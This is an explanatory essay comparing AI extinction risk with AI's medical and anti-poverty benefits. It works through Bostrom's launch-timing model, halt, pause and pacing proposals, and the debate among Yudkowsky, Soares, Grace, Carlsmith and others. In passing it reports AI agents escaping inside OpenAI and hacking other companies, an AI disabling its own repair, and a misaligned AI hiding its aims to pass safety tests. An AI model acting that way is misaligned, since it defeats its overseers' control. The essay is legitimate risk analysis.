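# AI's extinction risk against its benefits for medicine and poverty: how the two cases are weighed

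## What is being compared, and for which decision

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might speed up medical research enough to cure diseases that now kill millions of people a year, and it might raise incomes in poor countries. It might also cause a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently ends human control over the future. Many people believe both. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), head of the AI company Anthropic, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he also asks the industry to slow down because people could lose control of AI.

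Whether AI's benefits for medicine and poverty are worth the risk of extinction depends on which outcomes someone has in mind, whose lives count, and what decision is at hand. Public debate tends to reduce this to one yes-or-no question, as in the headline of CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* (2026).

### The basic terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom separates such risks from disasters humanity could recover from. An asteroid that kills everyone is an existential catastrophe, and so is a world dictatorship that never ends, even with billions of people living under it. A world war with conventional weapons is not, because the survivors can rebuild.

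Existential catastrophe is harder to define in borderline cases. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) asks whether to judge a catastrophe by how events turn out or by how the prospects looked at the time. Suppose AI systems seize control of every government and people have a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning it back. The catastrophe has already happened if we judge by prospects, but if we judge by outcome, it has happened only if people never regain control. A figure such as "a 10 percent risk" therefore means little unless its author says whether it covers extinction alone or loss of control as well, and by what date.

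Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Narrow systems, which are built for one task or field, such as predicting protein structures or reading scans, are not superintelligent, even if they beat every human at that task, as chess programs do. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, uses nearly the same definition of superintelligence and adds that a perfectly obedient one could still do enormous damage in the service of the wrong owner.

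American government documents now use the word "superintelligence" differently. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 directing federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The lawyer Jennifer Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the legal definitions of AI have not changed, so a federal text from late 2026 may use "superintelligence" for a program that reads X-rays.

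Expected value is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Rescuing ten people for certain and taking a 1 percent chance of rescuing a thousand both have an expected value of ten lives. Many people would still choose the certain rescue, so expected lives alone are not enough to decide what to do.

A separate question is whose lives to count. Suppose a virus left everyone now alive in good health but unable to have children. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on particular people, here those now alive, so the harm is the grief and hardship the virus causes them. On an impersonal view, the lives of people who might come to exist count too, and the virus is about as bad as anything could be. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, draws this distinction and then counts only people now alive. The mathematician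 Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds this choice very uncharacteristic, because Bostrom's earlier work did much to direct philosophers' attention to the far future.

Delay cost is the deaths and hardship that earlier AI would have prevented. Bostrom uses a figure of about 170,000 deaths a day, or some 62 million a year. Of these deaths, the delay cost of one year includes only those that AI would have prevented by arriving a year sooner. If the AI could prevent one death in ten (an invented share), that is about 6 million deaths. The delay cost is zero if hospitals would have got the same treatment from a narrow system anyway.

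### Three meanings of "the stronger case"

Someone who asks which case is stronger may want to know which has better evidence, which has more at stake, or which should decide a policy, and the answers can differ.

On evidence, the modest medical claims win easily. Doctors can run a trial to find out whether a scan-reading program catches more tumours. Nobody can run a trial on extinction, and Nielsen describes three further obstacles, which Nielsen calls "persuasion paradoxes":

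- Any route to extinction that people can now describe in detail is one that needs no superhuman intelligence to discover.
- A sufficiently strong argument would probably lead people to act, and so avert the disaster.
- Anyone able to work out a detailed way of killing everybody has good reason not to publish it.

All this explains why the evidence is thin but doesn't add to it. A sceptic can fairly reply that the evidence would be just as thin if the alarm were false.

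But the largest medical claims are not much better supported. Like the extinction claim, the claim that superintelligence would cure all disease is a forecast about a machine nobody has built. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, who has modelled how much extinction risk people would accept in return for faster growth, makes a similar point in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, saying that nobody can put a number on the likelihood of either the boom or the disaster. He also suspects that the two go together, because only AI capable enough to transform research may be capable enough to cause such a disaster. If so, doubts about how capable AI will become weaken both cases.

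Judged by stakes alone, extinction outweighs almost any benefit on an impersonal view. The gap is smaller on a person-affecting view, because everyone now alive will die anyway unless medicine changes radically, after another 40 years on average by Bostrom's rounded figure. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring that change can therefore count a very large benefit too.

Higher stakes do not settle the policy. If no available measure would lower the chance of extinction, how terrible extinction would be is no reason to give up a treatment. Likewise, excellent evidence that AI helps radiologists has little bearing on whether to ban superintelligence, because such a ban could still allow the radiologists' software. In the online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that working out the best timeline all things considered would require important factors that the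 paper leaves out.

### Five decisions

A **halt** stops the development of more capable general AI, with no fixed date for resuming. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* contains one such demand, from October 2025, for no superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that its development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. The demand sets no date, though its two conditions make it a little like a pause. A signatory writing in Asia Times calls it a global ban, unlike the temporary pause campaigners sought in 2023. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, go further. According to Bostrom, they want nations to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. While a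 halt lasts, no one gets the benefits that need more capable AI.

A **pause** is a temporary stop, meant to end at a stated time or once developers meet a safety condition. It gives up the same benefits for a limited period, and it improves safety only if people use the time well.

**Pacing** means continuing to develop AI but slowing the growth of its capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Laboratory employees asked for the option "to buy time" in a July 2026 letter that Reece (2026) quotes. Amodei's essay followed in September, and Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Supporting pacing does not commit anyone to a pause, and Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

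**Rules on release** govern which finished models reach customers, and after what checks. For example, a law might require developers to assess a model's risks before selling it. Such a rule can keep a model from helping a user build a weapon, but it offers much less protection against a model that goes wrong in the laboratory before release.

Another case is a **donor** with a million dollars to give. If a health charity saves a life for $5,000 (an invented price), the million saves 200 people. To match that among the 8.2 billion people now alive, a safety project would have to cut the chance of extinction by one part in 41 million, which is far too small to measure. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Existential risks* records the objection that these risks are so unlikely and so poorly understood that money does more good elsewhere. A donor can accept the objection and still want governments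 to regulate, because laws and grants have different effects.

### Why only the differences count

A choice between two options should depend only on what differs between them. If a malaria vaccine will arrive in 2028 whether or not AI companies slow down, it is not an argument against slowing down, however many children it saves. Likewise, a risk that a rule would leave unchanged is not an argument for the rule.

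Comparing AI's total benefit with its total risk would only settle an imaginary choice between having all of AI and never having any. Even a halt would leave existing systems in use. Amodei objects to picturing AI as a throw of "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that careful builders can change the odds. Someone who thinks the odds are far worse than Amodei does can still accept this point. Any option should be judged by the extra benefit it gives up and the extra risk it removes. A pause could make catastrophe more likely if careful developers stopped and reckless ones carried on. It would then lead to more deaths from both the added risk and the lost benefits.

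### A small example with invented numbers

Every figure in this example except the world's population is invented. Developers can launch a very capable AI now, with a 10 percent chance that it causes human extinction within a year of launch, or pause for ten years and then launch it, with a 5 percent chance. The AI would also produce a treatment that saves 5 million lives a year, and the pause would delay that treatment by ten years. Only the 8.2 billion people now alive are counted.

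The pause removes five percentage points of risk, and 5 percent of 8.2 billion is 410 million expected lives. It costs ten years of the treatment, or 50 million lives. The pause wins by about eight to one. (Strictly, the treatment saves nobody if extinction comes first, so the cost is nearer 45 million.)

How far would each input have to move, with the others held still, before the answer flips?

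| Input | In the example | The pause loses if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the chance of extinction | 5 percentage points | below about 0.6 points |
| Lives the treatment saves | 5 million a year | above 41 million a year |
| Length of the pause | 10 years | above 82 years |

The table omits the starting level of risk because the number of expected lives saved depends only on how many percentage points a pause takes off it. Lowering the chance of extinction from 60 percent to 55 would save 410 million expected lives, the same as lowering it from 10 percent to 5. Two people can therefore disagree widely about how dangerous AI is and still agree about the pause. They can also agree that the risk is 10 percent but disagree about whether ten years of safety work would lower it to 5 percent or only to 9.5, in which case the pause would do more harm than good.

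The third row mostly shows that a simple sum becomes unreliable over long periods, because after 82 years nearly everyone it counts would have died of something else.

The second row matters most for what follows. Saving 41 million lives a year means preventing about two-thirds of all deaths. No single drug could do that, but a general cure for ageing might, and Bostrom's timing model assumes medicine of that order. If the treatment prevented every death, a ten-year pause would lose about 620 million lives and save 410 million, so launching now would save more. That result is also fragile, because it depends on how many future people are counted among those extinction would deprive of a life. Counting about 4.2 billion makes the two sides equal, and counting more favours the pause.

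People who accept this arithmetic still disagree in roughly four ways. Some, including Yudkowsky and Soares, hold that the risk outweighs any benefit, so nobody should build superintelligence now. Bostrom argues that a long delay could easily cause more deaths than it prevents among people alive today. Amodei and others want to keep building but more slowly, because they believe a modest delay removes much of the danger and gives up little of the benefit. Others say the choice is false, because the medical advances and poverty relief people hope for may not need superintelligence.

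## The case that the risk outweighs any benefit

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, want to halt work on superintelligence because they expect AI built with today's methods to kill everyone, including the patients its builders hoped to cure. They still think it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own, as they write in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky spent several years trying to bring about such AI as fast as possible.

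Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Developers cannot yet control what a superintelligence would aim at.
2. A superintelligence with the wrong aims would kill everyone.
3. Nobody would be left to try again.
4. Extinction would therefore destroy the medical and economic benefits as well.
5. If developers wait, people can still have the cures later.

People who hold this view conclude that nobody should build an AI that could cause human extinction until developers know how to control its aims. Medical benefits come up only at the end of the argument, and how much they count depends on how well the earlier claims hold up.

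### Why they expect the wrong aims

In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares argues that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them. Engineers write the program that adjusts a model to fit enormous amounts of data, but they don't write the resulting model, and they understand little of it. When ChatGPT flattered its users too much, OpenAI could not find the flattery in the model and delete it. The company instead told the model to stop, which Soares says largely failed.

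Soares uses an analogy to evolution to argue that chatbots may not have the right aims, even though they are helpful most of the time and more so with each generation. Natural selection favoured humans who left descendants, and a taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat well. Later, people invented Oreos and birth control. Someone watching early humans could not have told whether they cared about reproduction itself or about things that led to it, because they would have had plenty of children either way. Similarly, a chatbot could be helpful because it has the right aims or because it has odd ones that overlap with them in training.

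This is a good reason not to be reassured by a polite chatbot, but it is no reason for alarm, since polite behaviour fits both theories and favours neither. Soares therefore has to rely on cases of odd behaviour, such as models that invent case law after users tell them not to, or that encourage a user's delusions although they can explain why that would be wrong. The analogy with evolution is also weak in one respect, because developers can test models for bad aims and retrain them, if only crudely, while evolution involved no such process.

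In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. This is strong evidence that developers do not reliably control their systems, but much weaker evidence that a more capable system would kill everyone.

Soares argues that AI would kill people as a side effect of pursuing its goals, not out of malice. An AI with almost any goal can get further with more energy and more computers, and people would die as it acquired them, as ants die when a skyscraper is built. An AI that cared a little about humans might still remake them, as people who were fond of wolves bred them into dogs. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) add in *The Problem*, the institute's introduction to the subject, that AI won't stop at the human level. In the board game Go,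 programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Taking over the world is a messier problem than Go, but the example shows that human ability is not a natural ceiling.

### Only one try

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky argues against the hope that people could fix an artificial superintelligence (ASI) once it was running. His example is NASA's Viking 1 lander, which had worked on Mars for six years when, in 1982, engineers sent it a software update to protect its battery. The update overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, and no later update could get through. The means of repair can itself fail, and an AI with the wrong aims would have a motive to disable it.

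Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thinks Yudkowsky often conflates having to succeed on the first critical try with being unable to learn anything beforehand. In a passage quoted in a comment on *Irretrievability*, Christiano separates the two and expects developers to learn a lot by trial and error. Yudkowsky grants that rehearsal helps. The builders of NASA's Mars Observer had earlier probes to learn from, vacuum chambers to test in and an excellent grasp of the physics, yet they lost contact with it three days before it was to enter orbit. The most likely cause was fuel vapour that leaked and built up over eleven months in space, under conditions nobody could fully reproduce on Earth.

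Both can be right, because having one try makes a failure final, while the likelihood of failure depends on how much people learn from the rehearsals. Space probes are also a slightly awkward comparison for someone who expects near-certain doom, since Viking 1 landed on Mars and worked for six years. Yudkowsky answers that NASA's engineers were far more careful than AI companies are.

### The people alive today

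Yudkowsky and Soares write that delaying superintelligence would let people die who could have been saved, except that superintelligence would kill "exactly the same people". They think a dying patient's choice is between slower medical progress and no future at all. They would put the effort into gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow AI systems instead. For those who die before a cure arrives, they recommend brain preservation, in the hope that later medicine could revive them.

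Others reach the same conclusion with less certainty about the danger. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, concedes that nobody knows whether the coming models will take control or cause extinction. In *Stop!* (2026), he pleads with developers to stop because they do not know how to align such models, that is, how to make the models' aims match the developers' own. He believes advanced AI will save lives, but thinks specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, can do this.

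If people alive today have an average of 40 years left, extinction next year would destroy about 330 billion years of life. The case doesn't depend on concern for people a thousand years from now, though counting them makes it stronger.

Haggstrom cares about future generations, but his main objection to early launch is that nobody has asked the living for their consent. He would require consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He guesses that the average person, offered a life of a thousand years in exchange for even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, would think the question mad. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that nobody has asked the sick whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure. The same objection applies to a halt, since nobody has asked patients with fatal diseases to agree to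 one.

### What can be undone

When people don't know whether an AI would be safe, it seems better to halt than to launch it, because they can correct a mistaken halt. If they later find that the AI would have been safe, they can build it then and have its cures from that day on. If they launch it and it isn't safe, everyone will die, leaving no one to correct the mistake.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) argues that the stakes of over-regulating AI are "minuscule" next to those of under-regulating it, and is puzzled by worldly people who worry about stopping AI too much. Grace expects even badly designed rules mostly to slow AI down by accident, and counts that as the same small kind of harm.

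That argument seems to pass too quickly over the harm bad rules can do. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) supports restraint in principle but worries that international restraint would concentrate power or unwisely give up ground to authoritarian governments. (Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself in the piece.) A rule that did either could cause lasting damage, even if it were later repealed.

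A harder problem is that humanity can recover a delayed benefit, but people who die in the meantime cannot. Someone who dies of pancreatic cancer in the third year of a halt in AI development never gets the cure, and for that person the loss is as irreversible as extinction would have been. If superintelligence could prevent every death, about 62 million people would suffer this loss in each year of the halt.

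Yudkowsky and Soares's replies only partly answer this objection. Gene therapy will help some patients, but not those whom only superintelligence could have saved. Nobody has ever revived a preserved brain, and very few people have arranged to have theirs preserved. Their best reply is still that superintelligence would kill these patients anyway, but its strength depends on how accurate their estimate of the risk is.

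Even so, part of the asymmetry remains. The losses from a halt build up year by year, so if the halt can be lifted, people can see the effects and change course. If they learn after three years that the AI would have been safe, the patients it would have saved in that time will have died, which is terrible, but people can prevent further deaths by lifting the halt. Extinction would kill everyone at once, so nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

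### Whether a halt would ever end

Grace thinks there is a low risk that AI development, once stopped, would not restart for an extremely long time. Grace compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, later generations are unlikely to forget about it.

On 30 November 2026, wolajacy (2026) argued the opposite in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate takes place. The post attributes AI progress to rapidly growing investment and to Moore's law, used here to mean the slow, steady improvement of computer chips. Investors fund bigger models because progress looks exponential, and it looks exponential largely because they keep funding them. In wolajacy's view, a pause would end this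 cycle, and because investors scare easily, it would probably lead to an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and interest, with only Moore's law still driving progress. Wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk, because without it everyone now alive will die anyway.

The economic argument is plausible, but it supports a long delay better than a permanent one. If a training run costs $10 billion today and the price of computing halves every two years (both figures are invented), the same run would cost about $300 million after ten years and about $10 million after twenty. At some point a government or a rich university could restart the work without an investment boom, unless civilisation had regressed.

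A long delay would still be bad for people alive today, since someone who is 70 now is unlikely to live to see a restart in 2056. Grace is probably right that humanity would get its chance back, but wolajacy may also be right that many of these people would not.

A company could also pause without losing all its momentum. In Irving (2026), *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving describes a company that stops training more capable models but moves its staff to alignment and products instead of firing them. It would still have customers and revenue, and it would resume training if its example did not lead others to pause. Yudkowsky and Soares want a much harsher plan, under which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI business would cease to exist. Irving's proposal does little to answer wolajacy's worry about that harsher plan.

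Carlsmith expects that a halt to AI development would be hard to maintain. Governments can monitor large stocks of chips, but they will find it much harder to monitor research into better algorithms. As algorithms improve, any chips that escape control can do more, so a halt might well collapse early. The more likely that is, the less reason there is to worry that nobody will be able to restart AI development.

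### Making people smarter first

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares propose using the time to create researchers a step or two beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann through biotechnology. They think alignment is solvable, but that today's scientists are too easily taken in by their own clever ideas to solve it on the first try. Smarter researchers might notice when they were fooling themselves. They would also have ordinary human emotions and motives, so other people could understand them far better than an artificial mind.

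Yudkowsky and Soares are much less confident about the plan to enhance researchers than they are about the danger. Biotech researchers have told them of promising approaches, but they are very uncertain whether the plan would work, and they acknowledge that people could reasonably fear a power grab. They insist that the plan cannot run alongside an AI race, since the enhanced researchers would need years or decades. Anyone who dislikes the plan can still support a halt, and Yudkowsky and Soares would welcome other ideas.

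Their proposal is meant to help with alignment, and medicine is at most a by-product. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), a blog post on human intelligence amplification, does argue that people would have less reason to gamble on AI if millions of geniuses were already working on cancer and ageing. That may be true in the long run, but if the method is applied to embryos, the first of those geniuses would need about twenty years to grow up, and most people who are seriously ill today cannot wait that long.

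### If the risk is 5 percent

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone's death is the expected result of smarter-than-human AI, and Soares complains that people mishear this as a tiny chance of disaster that deserves attention anyway. Some others who favour stopping are less pessimistic. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of such AI at about 50 percent.

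If the chance that superintelligence causes human extinction is only 5 percent, the reply that it would kill the same patients it was meant to save holds in one case out of twenty. In the other nineteen, people whom AI would have saved die because of the delay.

How long a halt could last and still save more lives than it loses depends on how many deaths the AI would prevent. The assumption least favourable to a halt is that AI would prevent every death as soon as it arrived. On that assumption, and if the halt removes the whole risk, the limit is about 6.6 years when the risk of extinction is 5 percent. It is 66 years at 50 percent and about 126 at 95 percent, which is longer than any human lifetime. (The longer figures are very rough.) If the AI would prevent only one death in ten, the limit at 5 percent rises to 66 years.

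Six or seven years may not be enough to make the risk very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that would take many years of slowdown. If "many" means fifteen, a halt fails this test when the extinction risk is 5 percent but passes easily when it is 50 percent. A fifteen-year halt would also pass at 5 percent if superintelligence brought good but not miraculous advances in medicine.

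A 5 percent chance of killing everyone would still far exceed the risks people have tolerated elsewhere. Mehta (2025), in *Ronak_Mehta's Shortform*, recalls that the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly would have let the atomic bomb go ahead only if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below about three in a million. Five percent is about 17,000 times that figure. Hans Bethe, who also worked on the bomb, later denied that there had been any such threshold, because ignition was impossible. When people feared that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, scientists offered an upper bound of one in fifty million, and the physicist Adrian Kent objected that even this meant 120 expected deaths. But the collider was not expected to produce cures, so its safety standard cannot simply carry over to a technology that might save millions of people a year.

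## The case that delay costs more lives than it saves

Opponents of slowing AI down argue that each year of delay leads to more deaths, because a more capable AI might save some of the 170,000 people who die every day. The investor Marc Andreessen made the argument harshly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which says that deaths are a form of murder if AI would have prevented them but was blocked. A November 2026 post by Wolajacy makes a milder version of the argument.

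Critics of slow drug approval call the people who die waiting an "invisible graveyard". The victims of a drug that should not have been approved can be identified, and their families can sue, but when a regulator delays a drug that works, patients die of their disease and nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved. Officials therefore get blamed for approving drugs too early and hardly ever for approving them too late, even when the delay kills more people.

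Some people compare a government that stops an AI company to a gunman who stops a surgeon mid-operation. Others reply that nobody sues a scientist for retiring a year before finding a cure. The gunman comparison fits a ban better than it fits a company's own decision to slow down. In both cases, counting only the deaths that delay would cause leaves out the deaths it would prevent.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is the most developed form of this case. It counts both the lives lost to delay and the lives saved by it, but only among people now alive. Its catastrophe probability is the chance that AI kills everyone.

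### Now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He estimates that the average person would live another 40 years without it, because world life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If it is launched, he assumes that medicine would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07 percent, the same as for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that constant rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

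Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, so it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

If AI added only 20 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. The threshold would rise to 67 percent if life after the launch were also twice as good, and to 93 percent if it were ten times as good.

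The arithmetic is correct but a poor guide to action. At a 96 percent risk, nearly all the expected years come from a 4 percent chance of a very long life. Bostrom told one critic that the model shows only when life expectancy goes up, and that it would be misleading to call a 97 percent risk "acceptable". The threshold also depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, an assumption about medicine that nobody has invented.

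Bostrom adds that people could tolerate an even higher chance of a misaligned superintelligence, plausibly 100 percent, because such an AI might not kill everyone. This conclusion assumes that only the length and quality of people's lives matter. Someone who thinks a permanent loss of human control is bad in itself would reject that assumption.

### When waiting pays

In practice, developers could also launch later, after more safety work. Let p be the chance of extinction if they launch today, r the proportion by which safety work cuts that chance each year, and m the yearly chance that a person dies of something else.

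Waiting a year lowers the chance of extinction by about p × r. Meanwhile a share m of the population dies. Those people would have gained from an immediate launch only if it had gone well, which has a chance of 1 − p, so the cost of the year is about m × (1 − p). Waiting therefore pays as long as

p × r / (1 − p) > m.

This rule is approximate because it ignores the ordinary years people live while they wait, but those are few beside 1,400. In the model m is 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year. If safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the rule gives these results:

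| Chance of extinction today | p × r / (1 − p) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.5 percent | Launch |
| 20 percent | 2.5 percent | Break even |
| 50 percent | 10 percent | Wait |

If launching AI now carries a 50 percent risk of extinction, the best wait under Bostrom's exact formula is 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to just under 19 percent. About a fifth of the people alive today would die during the wait, but the average person's chance of living to see a successful launch would rise from 50 percent to 64 percent.

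This is a stricter test than asking how long a halt could last before it caused more deaths than it prevented. A long halt can save lives overall even if its last few years cause more deaths than they prevent.

The next table gives the best wait for other starting risks and other rates of safety progress, from Bostrom's basic model.

| Yearly cut in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
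| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1 percent | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10 percent | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50 percent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90 percent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years where this table has 31.4, apparently by mistake, since its own formula gives 31.4.)

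Fast progress in reducing the risk favours a short wait because the work is soon done. Very slow progress also favours an early launch because waiting achieves little. The best wait is longest when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily.

The top right cell is the hardest to accept. In the model, it is best to launch at once when the chance of extinction is 95 percent and researchers are making no progress, because everyone would otherwise die anyway. Most people would conclude that nobody should launch in that situation. Haggstrom singles out this kind of result and says he does not favour a form of paternalism that gives people radically longer lives at a 95 percent risk of killing everyone.

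### Impatience, better lives and caution

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. Bostrom represents this with a discount rate, set at 3 percent a year in his middle case. At that rate, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as a year today.

Discounting at 3 percent makes 1,400 years of life worth about 33 undiscounted years and 40 years worth about 18, which lowers the now-or-never threshold from 97 percent to about 44 percent. With a starting risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 1 percent a year, it changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years. Bostrom writes that such checks do not overturn the basic result, but that seems to understate the effect of discounting, at least where safety progress is slow.

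If life after the launch becomes twice as good, the threshold at a 3 percent discount rate rises back to about 72 percent. But this effect has a limit, because a person who wants a wonderful future also wants to reach it. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, waiting would still be best whenever the risk was above about 34 percent, assuming safety work cut the risk by 10 percent a year.

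The last adjustment is for risk aversion over years of life, measured by the parameter gamma. A gamma of zero means that a person values 80 more years twice as much as 40. Bostrom uses 0.26, from studies of how people value longer and shorter lives. Together with the discount rate and the doubled quality of life, this gives a wait of 8.4 years when the risk of extinction starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Developers would then launch with the risk still at 21 percent. Without risk aversion, the wait would be 6.7 years.

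A gamma of 0.26 implies only mild caution. Ignoring discounting, a person with that gamma and 40 years left would accept a coin flip between dying today and living another 102 years, a bet that plenty of people would refuse.

The formula also works only for a gamma below 1. At 1 or above, dying today becomes infinitely bad, and no immediate launch with any risk at all could pass. (Charles Jones's economic model is also highly sensitive to this parameter.)

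### Why the pause comes late

Safety researchers do not yet have the system that will matter most. Once it exists, they can run it in confinement, look for ways it fails and use it to speed up their own research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of safety progress then, followed by diminishing returns. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about the first 3.6 months, 25 percent over the next year, 5 percent a year for the five years after that, and 2 percent a year from then on.

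If the risk is 20 percent when the system first exists, it falls to about 14 percent after 3.6 months and 10.5 percent after 1.3 years. After another five years it is still about 8 percent. The best pause is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years for 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years for 80 percent. These lengths recur because they are the points at which Bostrom assumes progress slows.

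Bostrom also asks what would happen if developers could speed up the stage before the system is built. Suppose the system is ten years away, the risk is 20 percent, and safety work meanwhile cuts it by 5 percent a year. Developers who keep to that schedule and then pause for 3.6 months would launch after 10.3 years at a risk of about 8 percent. If they could build the system at once and pause for 1.3 years, they would launch nine years sooner at a risk of 10.5 percent. The faster route is better in the model, so Bostrom sums up his findings as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

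Two assumptions may make the fast route look better than it is. The first is that ten years of preparation would not enlarge the burst of progress, although researchers with better theories and tools would probably learn more from the finished system. The second is that all the danger comes at launch, but an AI that escapes from a laboratory, as agents did at OpenAI in May 2026, can do damage before anyone decides to launch it.

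Developers may also not know how dangerous their system is. In another model, Bostrom treats seven starting risks, from 1 to 99 percent, as equally likely. Developers run a test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 20 percent risk fails one test in five. The best plan is to launch sooner after passes and later after failures, instead of setting the date in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk slightly, but people still gain on balance.

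Testing works only if dangerous systems fail more often than safe ones. Haggstrom warns that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its aims or its intelligence, in which case passing would be weak evidence of safety. Bostrom adds that the people in charge must be willing to let the results change their decision.

### Real death rates and smaller cures

The model's death rate of 2.5 percent a year is about three times the real rate of 0.76 percent, which is about 62 million deaths a year among 8.2 billion people. Both rates are compatible with an average of 40 years left to live, because real deaths are concentrated in old age, while the model gives people of every age the same risk of dying each year. The model therefore overstates how many deaths a short delay would cause.

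The now-or-never threshold does not change, since it depends only on the averages. The timing does. With a death rate of 0.76 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the break-even risk falls from 20 percent to about 7. Someone who starts at 20 percent should then wait up to ten years instead of a few months. (The true figure is somewhat lower, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.)

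The result for the late pause is more robust. Under the scenario with a burst of safety progress, the approximate rule still gives a pause of 1.3 years for a starting risk of 20 percent, because little progress follows the burst. For a starting risk of 50 percent, the pause lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3. So the advice to pause only briefly depends more on how quickly safety research runs out of easy gains, which nobody has measured.

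The size of the medical benefit matters at least as much. At a risk of 20 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of eight months if superintelligence adds 1,360 years to the average life. If it adds 20 years, the wait is nearly 11 years, even with the exaggerated death rate.

The lag between the AI's launch and the cures makes less difference to when developers should launch. New treatments have to pass trials and then reach people around the world, which might take ten years, but launching a year later would still delay the cures by a year.

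### If other medicine arrives first

People who expect to live a long time anyway have less reason to hurry the launch of superintelligence. Bostrom imagines a case in which people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years without it. It might then make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, because most people could expect to be alive to benefit, and they would lose less from the whole wait than they would from a ten-year wait today.

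He accepts that such a breakthrough could come from less capable AI or from ordinary research, but he gives no probability for it, which is a serious gap in a paper that models safety progress in detail. He does argue that near-superintelligent systems are more likely to raise death rates than lower them in the short run, because new weapons could spread quickly while medicines need trials, and a higher death rate would make the best pause shorter.

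A commenter on Bostrom's post argues that brain preservation would be a safer option than superintelligence for people who want to live longer. Bostrom thinks existing preservation methods may work well enough, but so few people use them that he has more hope for anti-ageing drugs, although progress on those drugs has been slow. He thinks that if people could become safe both individually and collectively, concern for those now alive would favour "a much slower and more risk-averse pace of AI development".

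### The old, the sick and the poor

No single launch date is best for everyone. A healthy 20-year-old can wait decades for a safer launch, but an 85-year-old probably can't. People in pain or poverty also have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom argues that anyone who gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore favour an earlier launch than the basic models suggest.

Poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom argues that their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, because their lives are shorter.

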